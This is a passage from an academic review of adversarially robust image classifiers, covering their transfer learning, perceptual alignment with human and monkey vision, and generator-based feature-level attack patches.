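When only a new last layer was trained, the robust networks led by 5.2 points on average, and the two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of that lead. When the whole network was retrained, the average lead fell to about 0.8 points.

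The same study used ResNet-50s as starting points for detecting objects and tracing their outlines. The best robust network beat the standard one on every task. But a slightly different standard ResNet-50, which the detection software was tuned for, scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust network at detecting objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs.

### Width, accuracy and a doubtful baseline

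The table reports the best of four designs, so it doesn't show where the gains come from. With the ResNet-50 alone and a new last layer, robust models lead by 0.5 points on food instead of 3.6, and by 0.1 on scenes instead of 2.8. Most of the difference comes from the widest network. Training it with a budget of just 0.01 raised its accuracy on food from 65.0% to 69.3%, and on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%.

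A budget of 0.01, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. Training with this budget had no consistent effect on the three narrower networks. It's therefore hard to attribute the jump to robustness, and the widest standard network may have been an unusually poor starting point.

This also affects Salman and colleagues' finding that robust networks transfer better as they get wider, while standard ones level off or get worse. An earlier study also found that width hurts standard networks, but here the decline depends largely on that one doubtful network. The CIFAR gains are more secure because all four designs showed them. The ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.6% with standard training to 94.8% with adversarial training at a budget of 3.

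ImageNet accuracy still matters among equally robust networks. Across six other designs trained with a budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted full-network accuracy on CIFAR-10 very closely (R² = 0.97, compared with 0.79 for their standard versions). Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help when the other is held fixed. But training with a budget of 3 lowers ImageNet accuracy a lot, and the extra robustness didn't always make up for it. The robust versions of all six designs beat the standard ones on CIFAR-10 but did worse on cars, flowers and pets.

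### The effect of image detail

The best budget for the CIFAR datasets was 1 to 3, while most of the other tasks did better with budgets about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspected that fine detail explained the difference, because CIFAR pictures are so small that they look blurry when enlarged to ImageNet size. To test this, they shrank the pictures in every dataset to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with a new last layer.

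| New task | Original: standard | Original: budget 3 | Shrunk: standard | Shrunk: budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 89.0% | 87.4% | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 28.6% |

On pets, shrinking the pictures turned the robust network's 8-point deficit into a 15-point lead. Standard networks seem to depend on fine detail that shrinking removes, while robust networks rely on it less. Mouton and colleagues found a similar reversal on degraded medical images. Much of the robust networks' advantage in transfer may therefore be specific to low-resolution targets, though Salman and colleagues treat resolution as only a rough measure of how much fine detail a task needs.

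### Few labelled examples

People use transfer learning because they have few labelled images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of labelled images from 100 to 25,600. They started from one standard and three robust ResNet-50s and retrained the last layer plus zero, one, three or nine of the preceding blocks of layers.

The best robust network, trained with an L2 budget of 3, beat the standard one on all six target datasets. Its lead was largest with the fewest images, and it learned faster. It helped most on photographs of house numbers and on handwritten Japanese characters, the two datasets least like ImageNet.

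All six datasets contain small pictures that had to be enlarged, so the effect of image detail probably contributed here too. Utrera and colleagues also tested this effect directly. On Caltech-101 pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the robust network reached 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they instead removed the finest detail with a filter, the networks reached 85.3% and 80.7%. They interpret the robust network's advantage as a preference for shapes over textures.

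Aggarwal and colleagues had found that random noise gave most of the benefit of adversarial training when they transferred models from house numbers to MNIST. In this study, noise also improved transfer on all six datasets, but by less than PGD did. Training with one PGD step worked almost as well as training with twenty.

Utrera and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a given prediction, to see what the retrained networks had learned from. On CIFAR-10, the most influential training image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The two networks' accuracies differed by only about five points, so the robust network's representation seems to group images more by what they show.

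Utrera and colleagues also discuss a contrary result by Shafahi and colleagues, who found that a robust ImageNet network transferred worse than a standard one to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shafahi and colleagues had trained that network against L∞ attacks, and Utrera and colleagues found that L2 training transferred better in their own tests. But the norm can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues found that L∞ training with a budget of 4/255 raised a ResNet-50's last-layer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.2% to 93.4%.

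### A theory of better representations

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, explain in a simple linear model how a network can get worse at its original tasks and still become a better starting point. There are many source tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs

x = y·μₜ + noise.

The vectors μₜ differ between tasks, but all are combinations of the same few directions in a high-dimensional space. A good representation consists of those directions. The learner fits a linear classifier β to each source task, extracts the directions the classifiers share, and uses only those for the new task.

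With an L2 attacker, the learner fits each source task by solving

minimise over ‖β‖₂ ≤ 1: −β·m + ε‖β‖₂,

where m is the average of y·x over the task's training data. If m is shorter than ε, the best β is zero and the task drops out. Otherwise β points along m, as in standard training. Adversarial training therefore discards the tasks with weak signals, whose classifiers are the noisiest, and the shared directions come from the clear tasks alone. It gives up on the weak source tasks entirely, yet the representation improves.

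An L∞ attacker changes the penalty to the sum of β's absolute values. That penalty sets β to zero in every coordinate where m is smaller than ε, which helps if only a few coordinates carry signal. Deng and colleagues show that standard training is already close to optimal when the tasks have equally strong signals that are not sparse.

In this model, adversarial training filters out the weak tasks, and a learner could get the same benefit by dropping them directly. ImageNet is a single task with a thousand classes, so it isn't obvious what corresponds to the weak tasks. The theory also doesn't address image resolution.

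Deng and colleagues also ran experiments with only a tenth of ImageNet's labels. Adversarial training alone, with an L2 budget of 1, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8%. Using another network's guesses as labels for the remaining images raised it to 78.8% without adversarial training, and the two methods together raised it to 87.8%. The gains nearly add up, which suggests that adversarial training does something other than make up for missing labels. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the two methods together raised accuracy from 51.0% to 69.5%.

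### Adversarial examples as extra training data

AdvProp uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on the original task. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy partly because clean and attacked images have different statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. If a batch mixes the two kinds of image, the average and spread fit neither kind well.

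AdvProp gives the network a second set of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. At each update, the training program

1. attacks a batch of clean images, using the second set of layers
2. passes the clean images through the first set and the attacked images through the second
3. updates the shared weights on both.

The finished network drops the second set, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points. It also improved scores by 6.5 points on images with added blur, noise and similar damage, and by 4.8 points on images with altered textures. The larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra data.

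Xie and colleagues found that larger networks gained more, but the network doesn't have to be very large. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a 0.8-point gain on ImageNet for a ResNet-50. So adversarial examples can raise clean accuracy even on a large dataset, provided the network processes them separately and also trains on clean images.

### Image similarity in robust CLIP models

A representation can also be useful without any new training, for example to measure how similar two pictures are. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compared such measurements with human judgements on two benchmarks, NIGHTS and BAPPS. In both, people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others was more like it. A network makes the same choice by comparing the pictures' embeddings. NIGHTS has computer-generated pictures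 that vary in features such as pose, colour and number of objects, while BAPPS has small image patches with various distortions.

They made CLIP image encoders robust by fine-tuning them on ImageNet for two passes, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. One method, TeCoA, uses the class labels. The other, FARE, uses no labels and only keeps the embedding φ of an attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one:

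minimise over φ: max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ) ‖₂².

The last column below gives the encoders' average accuracy on 13 other classification datasets, where CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the image.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 60.2% |
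| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 46.8% |

Robust fine-tuning brought the encoders closer to human judgements on both benchmarks. The extra training on ImageNet could explain some of TeCoA's gain but hardly any of FARE's, because without attacks FARE's loss is zero from the start and the encoder would have nothing to learn. DINO, an image encoder trained without text or labels, also improved, though only from 90.2% to 90.9% on NIGHTS.

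The advantage disappeared when Croce and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt encoders on NIGHTS itself. The standard encoder reached 95.4% and the robust ones 95.3% and 95.0%. The advantage also doesn't extend to every kind of similarity. On a benchmark where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the standard encoder scored 50.7%, FARE 51.2% and TeCoA 48.1%. Robust encoders were also worse at finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark.

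The classification column is a reason for caution in applying the 2020 results to large pretrained encoders. The tests differ, since these encoders classified images from class names alone, without a newly trained last layer. Part of the loss may also come from fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is much narrower than the roughly two billion images CLIP was first trained on. Still, the same fine-tuning that improved the encoders' similarity judgments lowered their classification accuracy by more than ten points.

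Croce and colleagues also inverted the embeddings, starting the search from a nearly grey image. The search produced noise with standard CLIP, but with the robust versions it recovered the subject, colours and layout of the original, and even some small lettering, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. They then used other models to compare the recovered images with the originals. The average similarity, measured with standard DINO, was 0.07 for standard CLIP and 0.43 for the FARE version.

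They also made pictures from text with a search that averages over 32 altered views of the image, similar to the one Fort and Whitaker used. With this search, standard CLIP also produced recognisable pictures, but the robust encoders produced clearer ones with less fine-grained noise. A better search therefore provides some of the benefits of robust training, but not all of them.

### Robustness on the new task

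Higher accuracy on a new task doesn't mean the network resists attacks there. Salman and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered images. Utrera and colleagues report that Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust network loses robustness as more of its layers are retrained.

Lighter retraining may avoid this. Croce and colleagues trained the FARE encoder on NIGHTS without attacks, using LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the existing weights. The encoder's accuracy under attack rose from 74.3% to 85.6%. They suggest that NIGHTS is easy enough for the encoder to rely on a few features that were already very robust.

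Robustness can also carry over while accuracy falls. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) observed that attacks on one CLIP model often fail on another with a different design. They trained the first model to copy the second one's answers on the attacked images. This made it more robust on datasets it had not trained on, but its accuracy on ordinary food photographs fell from 75% to 61%. To prevent most of that loss, they added a slow first phase of training and repeatedly mixed the weights from that phase back in later.

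## Experiments on people and brains

So far, the evidence that robust networks are closer to human vision has come mostly from pictures that researchers judged themselves. Experiments can test this claim by asking people to name what an image shows, or by comparing networks with recordings from monkey and human brains.

### Model metamers

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same colour, because they cause the same response in the eye. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Similarly, a model metamer is an input that differs from a given image but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network.

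Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by representation inversion, at many layers instead of only the second-to-last. They started from noise and took 24,000 gradient steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the layer's activations for the original image and A′ its activations for the altered noise. In these networks, matching one layer also matches every later layer, so the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues discarded a metamer if the label differed, or if its activations were no closer to the original's than chance would produce.

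A network that recognises objects has to ignore some differences, such as those in lighting and pose. If it ignores only what people also ignore, people should recognise its metamers as the same kind of object. Failing this test shows that the network ignores something people need for recognition, but passing proves little, because a network that copied its input would also pass.

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 category icons. About 20 people took part in each of 12 experiments. They classified roughly 89% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

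For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from self-supervised networks were no easier to recognize at the last layers. Training networks on images with scrambled textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognize than those of standard networks at any layer.

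Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in all five networks that Feather and colleagues tried first. The effect was large, with a partial η² (the share of variance that a factor explains once other factors are set aside) above 0.85 in every comparison with a standard network. Training on random noise of the same size didn't have this benefit. But metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. People also chose from only 16 answers, which makes recognition look better than it is, since a badly distorted image may still give a clue.

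They also added a smoothness rule to the search on a standard AlexNet. This helped, but less than adversarial training did, which fits Croce and colleagues' results with CLIP encoders.

The same method works on sound. Participants heard two-second clips and picked the middle word from 793 options. Late-layer metamers from standard speech networks sounded like noise. Adversarial training on the sound wave made the metamers easier for participants to recognize in four of five comparisons. Adversarial training on the network's cochleagram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, improved recognition more.

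### Robustness and recognisable metamers

More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

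Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust in their tests. One blurs its internal images before shrinking them, which prevents a distortion called aliasing. The other, VOneAlexNet, begins with filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain. The anti-aliased network had much more recognisable metamers.

However, the robustness of VOneAlexNet is doubtful. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) excluded all seven VOne networks because AutoAttack could not run on them properly, and it suggests that earlier tests overestimated the networks' robustness. The weak correlation within the adversarially trained group is therefore better evidence than VOneAlexNet that robustness and recognisable metamers do not always occur together.

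Feather and colleagues tested one network's metamers on other networks, which mostly failed to recognize the ones that people failed to recognize. So each network seems to be insensitive to particular differences that affect both people and other networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were also easier for other networks to recognize, which suggests that the training removes some of these quirks.

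If the quirks differ between networks, an image that matches several networks at once should avoid most of those quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. It scored each metamer by how often about 25 other networks labeled it correctly.

Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even from late layers, whether or not the networks were robust. On average, other networks labelled 42% of the late-layer metamers correctly, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. Recognisable metamers therefore don't require adversarial training, although several standard networks together may be more robust than any one of them alone.

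Groups of robust vision transformers gave a different result. Their metamers looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve overall texture but lose details that other networks need. They didn't test the metamers on people, so the mislabelling may partly reflect weaknesses in the other networks.

People might have individual quirks of this kind too. Feather and colleagues could not check this, because making metamers this way requires access to a system's internal responses. *MAME* (2025) uses a more indirect method, in which people's live responses guide a search for changes they can't see. Changes based on the lowest layer of a convolutional network had to be larger before people noticed them, which suggests that this layer matches human perception less well than higher layers do.

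That result can be consistent with Feather and colleagues' finding that early layers gave the most recognisable metamers, because *MAME* measures whether people notice a difference, while the metamer experiments measure whether they can still name the object. People can miss a change that strongly affects a low layer's activations, and they can name an object in an image that looks obviously altered.

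### Small perturbations and human choices

Adversarial examples are interesting partly because people seem unaffected by them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, questioned this by showing people images only briefly. They chose perturbations that transferred well between networks, and they matched the networks' first processing steps to those of human vision. The perturbations influenced how people classified the images.

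*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment by several of the same researchers. They attacked a group of networks with an L∞ budget of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Thirty-eight people saw each image briefly and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For comparison, they also saw images with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size but mostly stops it from fooling networks.

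People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial version (95% confidence interval), and Cohen's d was 0.66, usually considered a medium effect. But the perturbation was large enough that it may have hidden part of the animal. With unlimited time, people still confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of the comparison images, so brief viewing can't fully explain the errors.

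Veerabadran and colleagues avoided most of these problems in three further experiments. Participants looked at two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the answer. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255.

| Version the networks favoured | Alternative | Participants | Bias above chance (95% interval) |
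|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards the photograph's own class | Perturbed away from that class | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class | Same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Perturbed towards another class | Perturbed towards a third class | 389 | 5–7 points |

The bias grew with the perturbation budget and appeared for every target class. The comparison between two wrong classes is the most convincing. People preferred the version perturbed towards "cat" when asked for a cat and the other version when asked for a truck, which damage to the original object can't easily explain. Still, people were choosing between two nearly identical pictures, and they agreed with the networks only slightly more often than chance. These results don't suggest that they mistook one object for another.

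Making people choose from a fixed set of answers can also exaggerate how much they agree with neural networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often predict the labels networks gave to adversarial images, including handwritten digits and images that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

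Many of the disputed images were plainly artificial or heavily altered, so the dispute doesn't apply directly to Veerabadran and colleagues' subtler perturbations. But the dispute is a reason to prefer experiments that give participants more answer choices and compare different ways of making the images.

### Robust networks that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and had them choose from nine answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The images came from PGD attacks on ResNet-50s that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received.

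The main comparisons allowed image changes with an L2 length of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of length 30 don't affect what people see in an image.

People kept reporting the original animal when the perturbations came from a standard network, but about 90% of their answers no longer matched it when the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget had no effect.

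The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on a brief glimpse. It also occurred with photographs collected from the internet and social media (55%) and with pure noise (70%). But people were still less sensitive than networks. The perturbation had to be about twice as large for people to be disrupted as often as a second robust network trained in the same way.

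The effect on people also depended on the network's training budget. Perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from one trained at 3, and training at 10 gave no further benefit. Aggarwal and colleagues had found visibly aligned gradients at very small budgets, so gradients may look meaningful at training budgets well below those needed to change what people see.

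Gaziv and colleagues call the results "wormholes", short paths through the space of images that connect very different human perceptions, and present them as evidence that human vision is less stable than people assumed. However, a budget of 30, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps, which is easy to see. Santurkar and colleagues used a budget of 40 to draw whole objects. A budget of 30 may be enough to draw a recognisable dog over a faded frog using a robust network, and a person who answers "dog" is then arguably right.

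That makes the experiment weaker evidence that people have adversarial examples in the usual sense. It is still strong evidence that a robust network's gradients point towards things people recognise, because the participants didn't choose the pictures and the standard network got the same budget.

Perturbations can also make an image easier to recognise. Talbot and colleagues used this to teach people unfamiliar visual categories in *L-WISE* (2024). Their method uses a robust network in two ways:

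- It predicts how hard each training image is to recognise, and learners start with easy images before moving to harder ones.
- It enhances the images with small perturbations, and the perturbation budget shrinks as training continues.

Learners who trained this way were significantly more accurate on a final test than those who saw ordinary images in random order, and they finished the same number of training trials sooner. The test images were unaltered and randomly selected, so the improvement carried over to ordinary pictures. Part of the benefit may come from the order of the images, which uses the network's predictions and doesn't require altering the images.

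### Comparisons with brain recordings

People's answers show only the result of their visual processing. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared an earlier stage in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, using recordings from V4 and IT, two areas of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. Two macaques had looked at 3,200 images from eight classes while electrodes recorded about 100 neurons in each animal.

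For any two classes, such as boats and cars, the method finds the direction in a representation that best separates them. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how boat-like or car-like it is. The researchers calculate this variable for a network and a monkey, then correlate the values within each class. A high correlation means that the same boats are the most car-like in both representations. The researchers compare images within a class because any two accurate systems would separate boats from cars.

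Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, so they split each set of neurons or network units into halves and compute

corrected correlation = (average correlation between the two systems) / (average correlation between halves of the same system).

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
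| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks of different designs more similar to each other but not to the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys. Robust networks usually have lower accuracy, so by that trend alone they should have been more similar to the monkeys than standard networks were.

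The monkey-to-monkey figure comes from a single pair of animals, and the images may not have meant much to them. Gaziv and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found robust networks *more* similar to the monkey brain. The choice of measure probably explains some of the disagreement. A common method fits new weights to predict each neuron's response from a network's activations, and a flexible fit can succeed even if the network relies on other information to classify images. Feather and colleagues found that such scores were similar across networks and didn't significantly predict how recognisable each network's metamers were.

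McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, found a way to separate networks that predict the brain equally well. They used scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, and focused on brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places. For each network, they trained a linear readout to predict a region's response. They then attacked the combined model, looking for the small change that altered the predicted response r most:

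sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | r(x + δ) − r(x) |.

Adversarial noise with a budget of 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot test, could push a standard model's prediction for the face region far outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. Models built on robust ResNet-50s predicted the scans about as well as the standard model and were far more stable.

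The attacks also showed which direction of image change each model was most sensitive to. Attacks on one standard model often failed on others, so these models reached similar predictions in different ways. Attacks on robust models worked on other models more often and changed the image in meaningful ways. McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as a sign that robust models and the brain are sensitive to some of the same directions.

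The nine robust networks in the macaque study are a reason to doubt that step, because they agreed closely with each other but matched the monkeys no better than standard networks did. McNeal and Ratan Murty's robust models also have the same design and training method, which could explain why they share sensitive directions. Their attacks predict how a brain region would respond to an altered image, but nobody has yet tested those predictions by showing the images to people in a scanner.

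Some direct evidence comes from monkeys. Gaziv and colleagues cite recordings by Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that single units in robust networks were about as sensitive to small perturbations as recording sites in the monkey brain. Robust networks also predicted directions in which those sites were unexpectedly sensitive. This supports McNeal and Ratan Murty's approach, but it also means that stability alone doesn't show that a network is brain-like, since real neurons can be sensitive to small, well-chosen changes.

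### Whether human-like models are more robust

If human-like vision and robustness are correlated, networks that resemble people more should also resist attacks better. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests based on brain recordings, human behaviour and performance on altered or unusual images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at L∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

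Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% at the smallest perturbation budget and was not significantly related to robust accuracy at larger ones. Some individual benchmarks explained much more, especially those that measured responses to texture or whether a network classifies by shape instead of texture. With so many benchmarks, some strong correlations could arise by chance, but several separate tests of texture and shape showed the same pattern.

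Feather and colleagues found that training networks on texture-scrambled images made them rely more on shape but didn't help with metamers. So a network can become more human-like on one measure without improving on another. The budgets were also at most a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, chosen so that ordinary networks would still get some images right. These results may therefore not apply to strongly robust networks.

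A correlation across existing networks can't show what would happen if someone deliberately made a network more brain-like. Dapello and colleagues (2022), cited by Qian and colleagues, tested this by training networks to match recordings from monkey IT. The training made the networks more robust and also made them behave more like people.

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, looked at another property of human vision. As a natural video plays, its pixels follow a winding path through the space of images, but people's internal representation follows a straighter one. For a network, they measured the angle between one change and the next:

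cₜ = arccos( v̂ₜ · v̂ₜ₊₁ ).

Here v̂ₜ is the direction in which the representation moves between two frames, and an angle of 0 means a straight path. All the adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their standard versions, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Among CIFAR-10 networks, straighter paths correlated with higher robust accuracy. Networks built to resist blur, noise or small image shifts didn't straighten videos in this way.

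Part of the straightening may come from reduced jitter. If a representation jumped randomly around a fixed point, the average angle between successive changes would be about 120 degrees. A robust network responds less to tiny differences between frames, so its representations should follow a straighter path even if they don't capture movement in a more human-like way. Harrington and colleagues also found that adversarial training didn't generally straighten the representations of networks that outline objects, so the effect depended on the task.

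### Why the measurements disagree

These studies measure at least three things that can vary separately. Local sensitivity is how strongly a system responds to small changes in one image, and in which directions. Global similarity is whether two systems arrange many ordinary images in the same way. Recognisability is whether people can identify the images that a network treats as equivalent.

Suppose a network computes its score for "boat" by adding the strength of a visible shape, which varies by about 1 between photographs, to 100 times the strength of a faint pattern, which varies by only 0.001. The pattern then makes the score vary by about 0.1 between photographs. If training removed the pattern from the score, the new scores would still correlate at about 0.995 with the old ones, so the network's global similarity to a monkey would hardly change. But its local sensitivity would fall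 sharply, because an attacker who shifted the pattern by 0.05 would have changed the old score by 5 and would not change the new one.

Real adversarial training changes more than this. Qian and colleagues found that robust networks also arrange ordinary images differently than standard networks do, but this doesn't make them more similar to the monkeys. The stable predictions in McNeal and Ratan Murty's models and the low correlations in the macaque study can both be correct.

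A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, because robustness only requires it to ignore small changes that people ignore. To have recognisable metamers, it must respond to the changes that matter to people. For example, a system that measured only an image's average colour would barely respond to small perturbations, but its metamers would include every picture with the same average colour.

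Adversarial training may still make metamers easier to recognise because, as in Engstrom and colleagues' inversions, the search has to change its starting image much more to match a robust network's activations. Those larger changes tend to add visible parts of the object. That would explain why metamers from robust networks are clearly easier to recognise than those from standard networks, even if not every further gain in robustness helps.

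Gaziv and colleagues' experiment combines local sensitivity with recognisability. It shows that following a robust network's gradient from a photograph produces an image people can name, which is what Talbot and colleagues needed for teaching. It doesn't test whether the network and a person find the same ordinary photographs difficult, or whether they ignore the same differences.

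## Feature-level and semantic attacks as case studies of model failure

Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to generate the perturbations that changed what people saw. Most networks in use are standard, and ordinary attacks on them produce changes that look like noise. To find out which real objects or settings make a standard network fail, researchers need attacks that change images in ways people can describe.

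### Why pixel-level attacks explain so little

A pixel-level attack shows that a model can fail but doesn't help people predict the next failure, because they can't put the perturbation's pattern into words and so don't know what to look for in other images. The perturbation still contains information about the model. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that attacks and gradient-based explanations use essentially the same gradient. Other networks also learned from perturbations in the experiments with wrong labels.

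"Pasting a traffic light onto a bee makes the network answer 'fly'" is a more useful finding, because anyone can test it on new photographs. To get findings like this, an attacker can leave the pixels alone and adjust the settings z of a program G that produces pictures:

minimise over z: L( f(G(z)), target class ).

If every z gives a meaningful picture, people can describe every failure the search finds. But changing z may also change the correct answer. A perturbation of 8/255 leaves a bee looking like a bee, but a new shape or object might turn it into a fly, and then "fly" would be right. An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model's answer differs from a person's, so the results depend heavily on who checked the images and how.

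Attacks on meaningful properties are called semantic attacks, and they differ in what they change:

- Some change the pose or lighting of objects in a rendered scene. Leclerc and colleagues (2021) used a 3D simulator for this and then rebuilt the scenes by hand with real objects, according to Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) in *DiG-IN*.
- Some change colour, size, background or weather, for example by filling in a fixed template for a text-to-image generator. Each failure comes with a description, but the search can't find anything that isn't on the list.
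- Feature-level attacks change the internal state of an image generator, so the generator's training determines what can appear.
- Copy/paste attacks insert one natural image into another. They suggest combinations of real objects that could cause errors, and people have already used pasted images to get pornography past content filters.

### Building a patch with a generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used the third kind of attack to design the fourth. Earlier feature-level attacks had mostly targeted small networks trained on digits, faces or street scenes. Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using BigGAN as the generator. To make a patch, the program

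1. adds a learned change δ to the output of one of the generator's internal layers
2. runs the rest of the generator to turn the result into a small picture
3. randomly blurs, rotates and recolours the picture, then pastes it at a random place in a photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the area
4. computes the network's loss for the target class over many photographs, and uses the gradient to improve δ.

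In symbols, the search is

minimise over δ: E[ L( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y ) ] + R.

A is the photograph x with the patch distorted by t and pasted in at location l, C is the network under attack, and y is the target class. One patch has to work across many photographs, positions and distortions, so it can't exploit the details of a single image.

Two variants alter one region of a generated picture. A region attack does this by replacing a block of the generator's internal activations. A generalised patch is the altered region, cut out in its own shape and pasted elsewhere. Square patches generally worked best.

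R is a penalty. Without it, the easiest way to make a network answer "fly" might be to draw a fly, which would reveal nothing. The full version is

R = λ₁·(roughness) + λ₂·(how fake the patch looks) + λ₃·(uncertainty about what it shows) − λ₄·(loss for the target class).

The second term uses BigGAN's discriminator, the network its generator was trained to fool. The last two use a classifier that sees only the patch. Together, the terms favour a realistic patch that clearly depicts one thing other than the target. Casper and colleagues used robust ResNet-50s as the patch-only classifier because this made the patches easier to interpret.

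The disguise was imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly looked like a crane but also had some of a pufferfish's pattern and colouring, which may have been more prominent when the patch was small.

To test whether patches worked outside the computer, Casper and colleagues made 100, printed the ten strongest and photographed each beside nine objects. The network gave the target class an average probability of 31%, compared with 0.24% when they digitally pasted in real photographs of the target class. Even allowing for the choice of the ten best, a patch that works so much better than a real photograph of the target probably contains more than the object people see in it. Any description of its visible content is therefore only a hypothesis about why it works.

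### Testing the description with real objects

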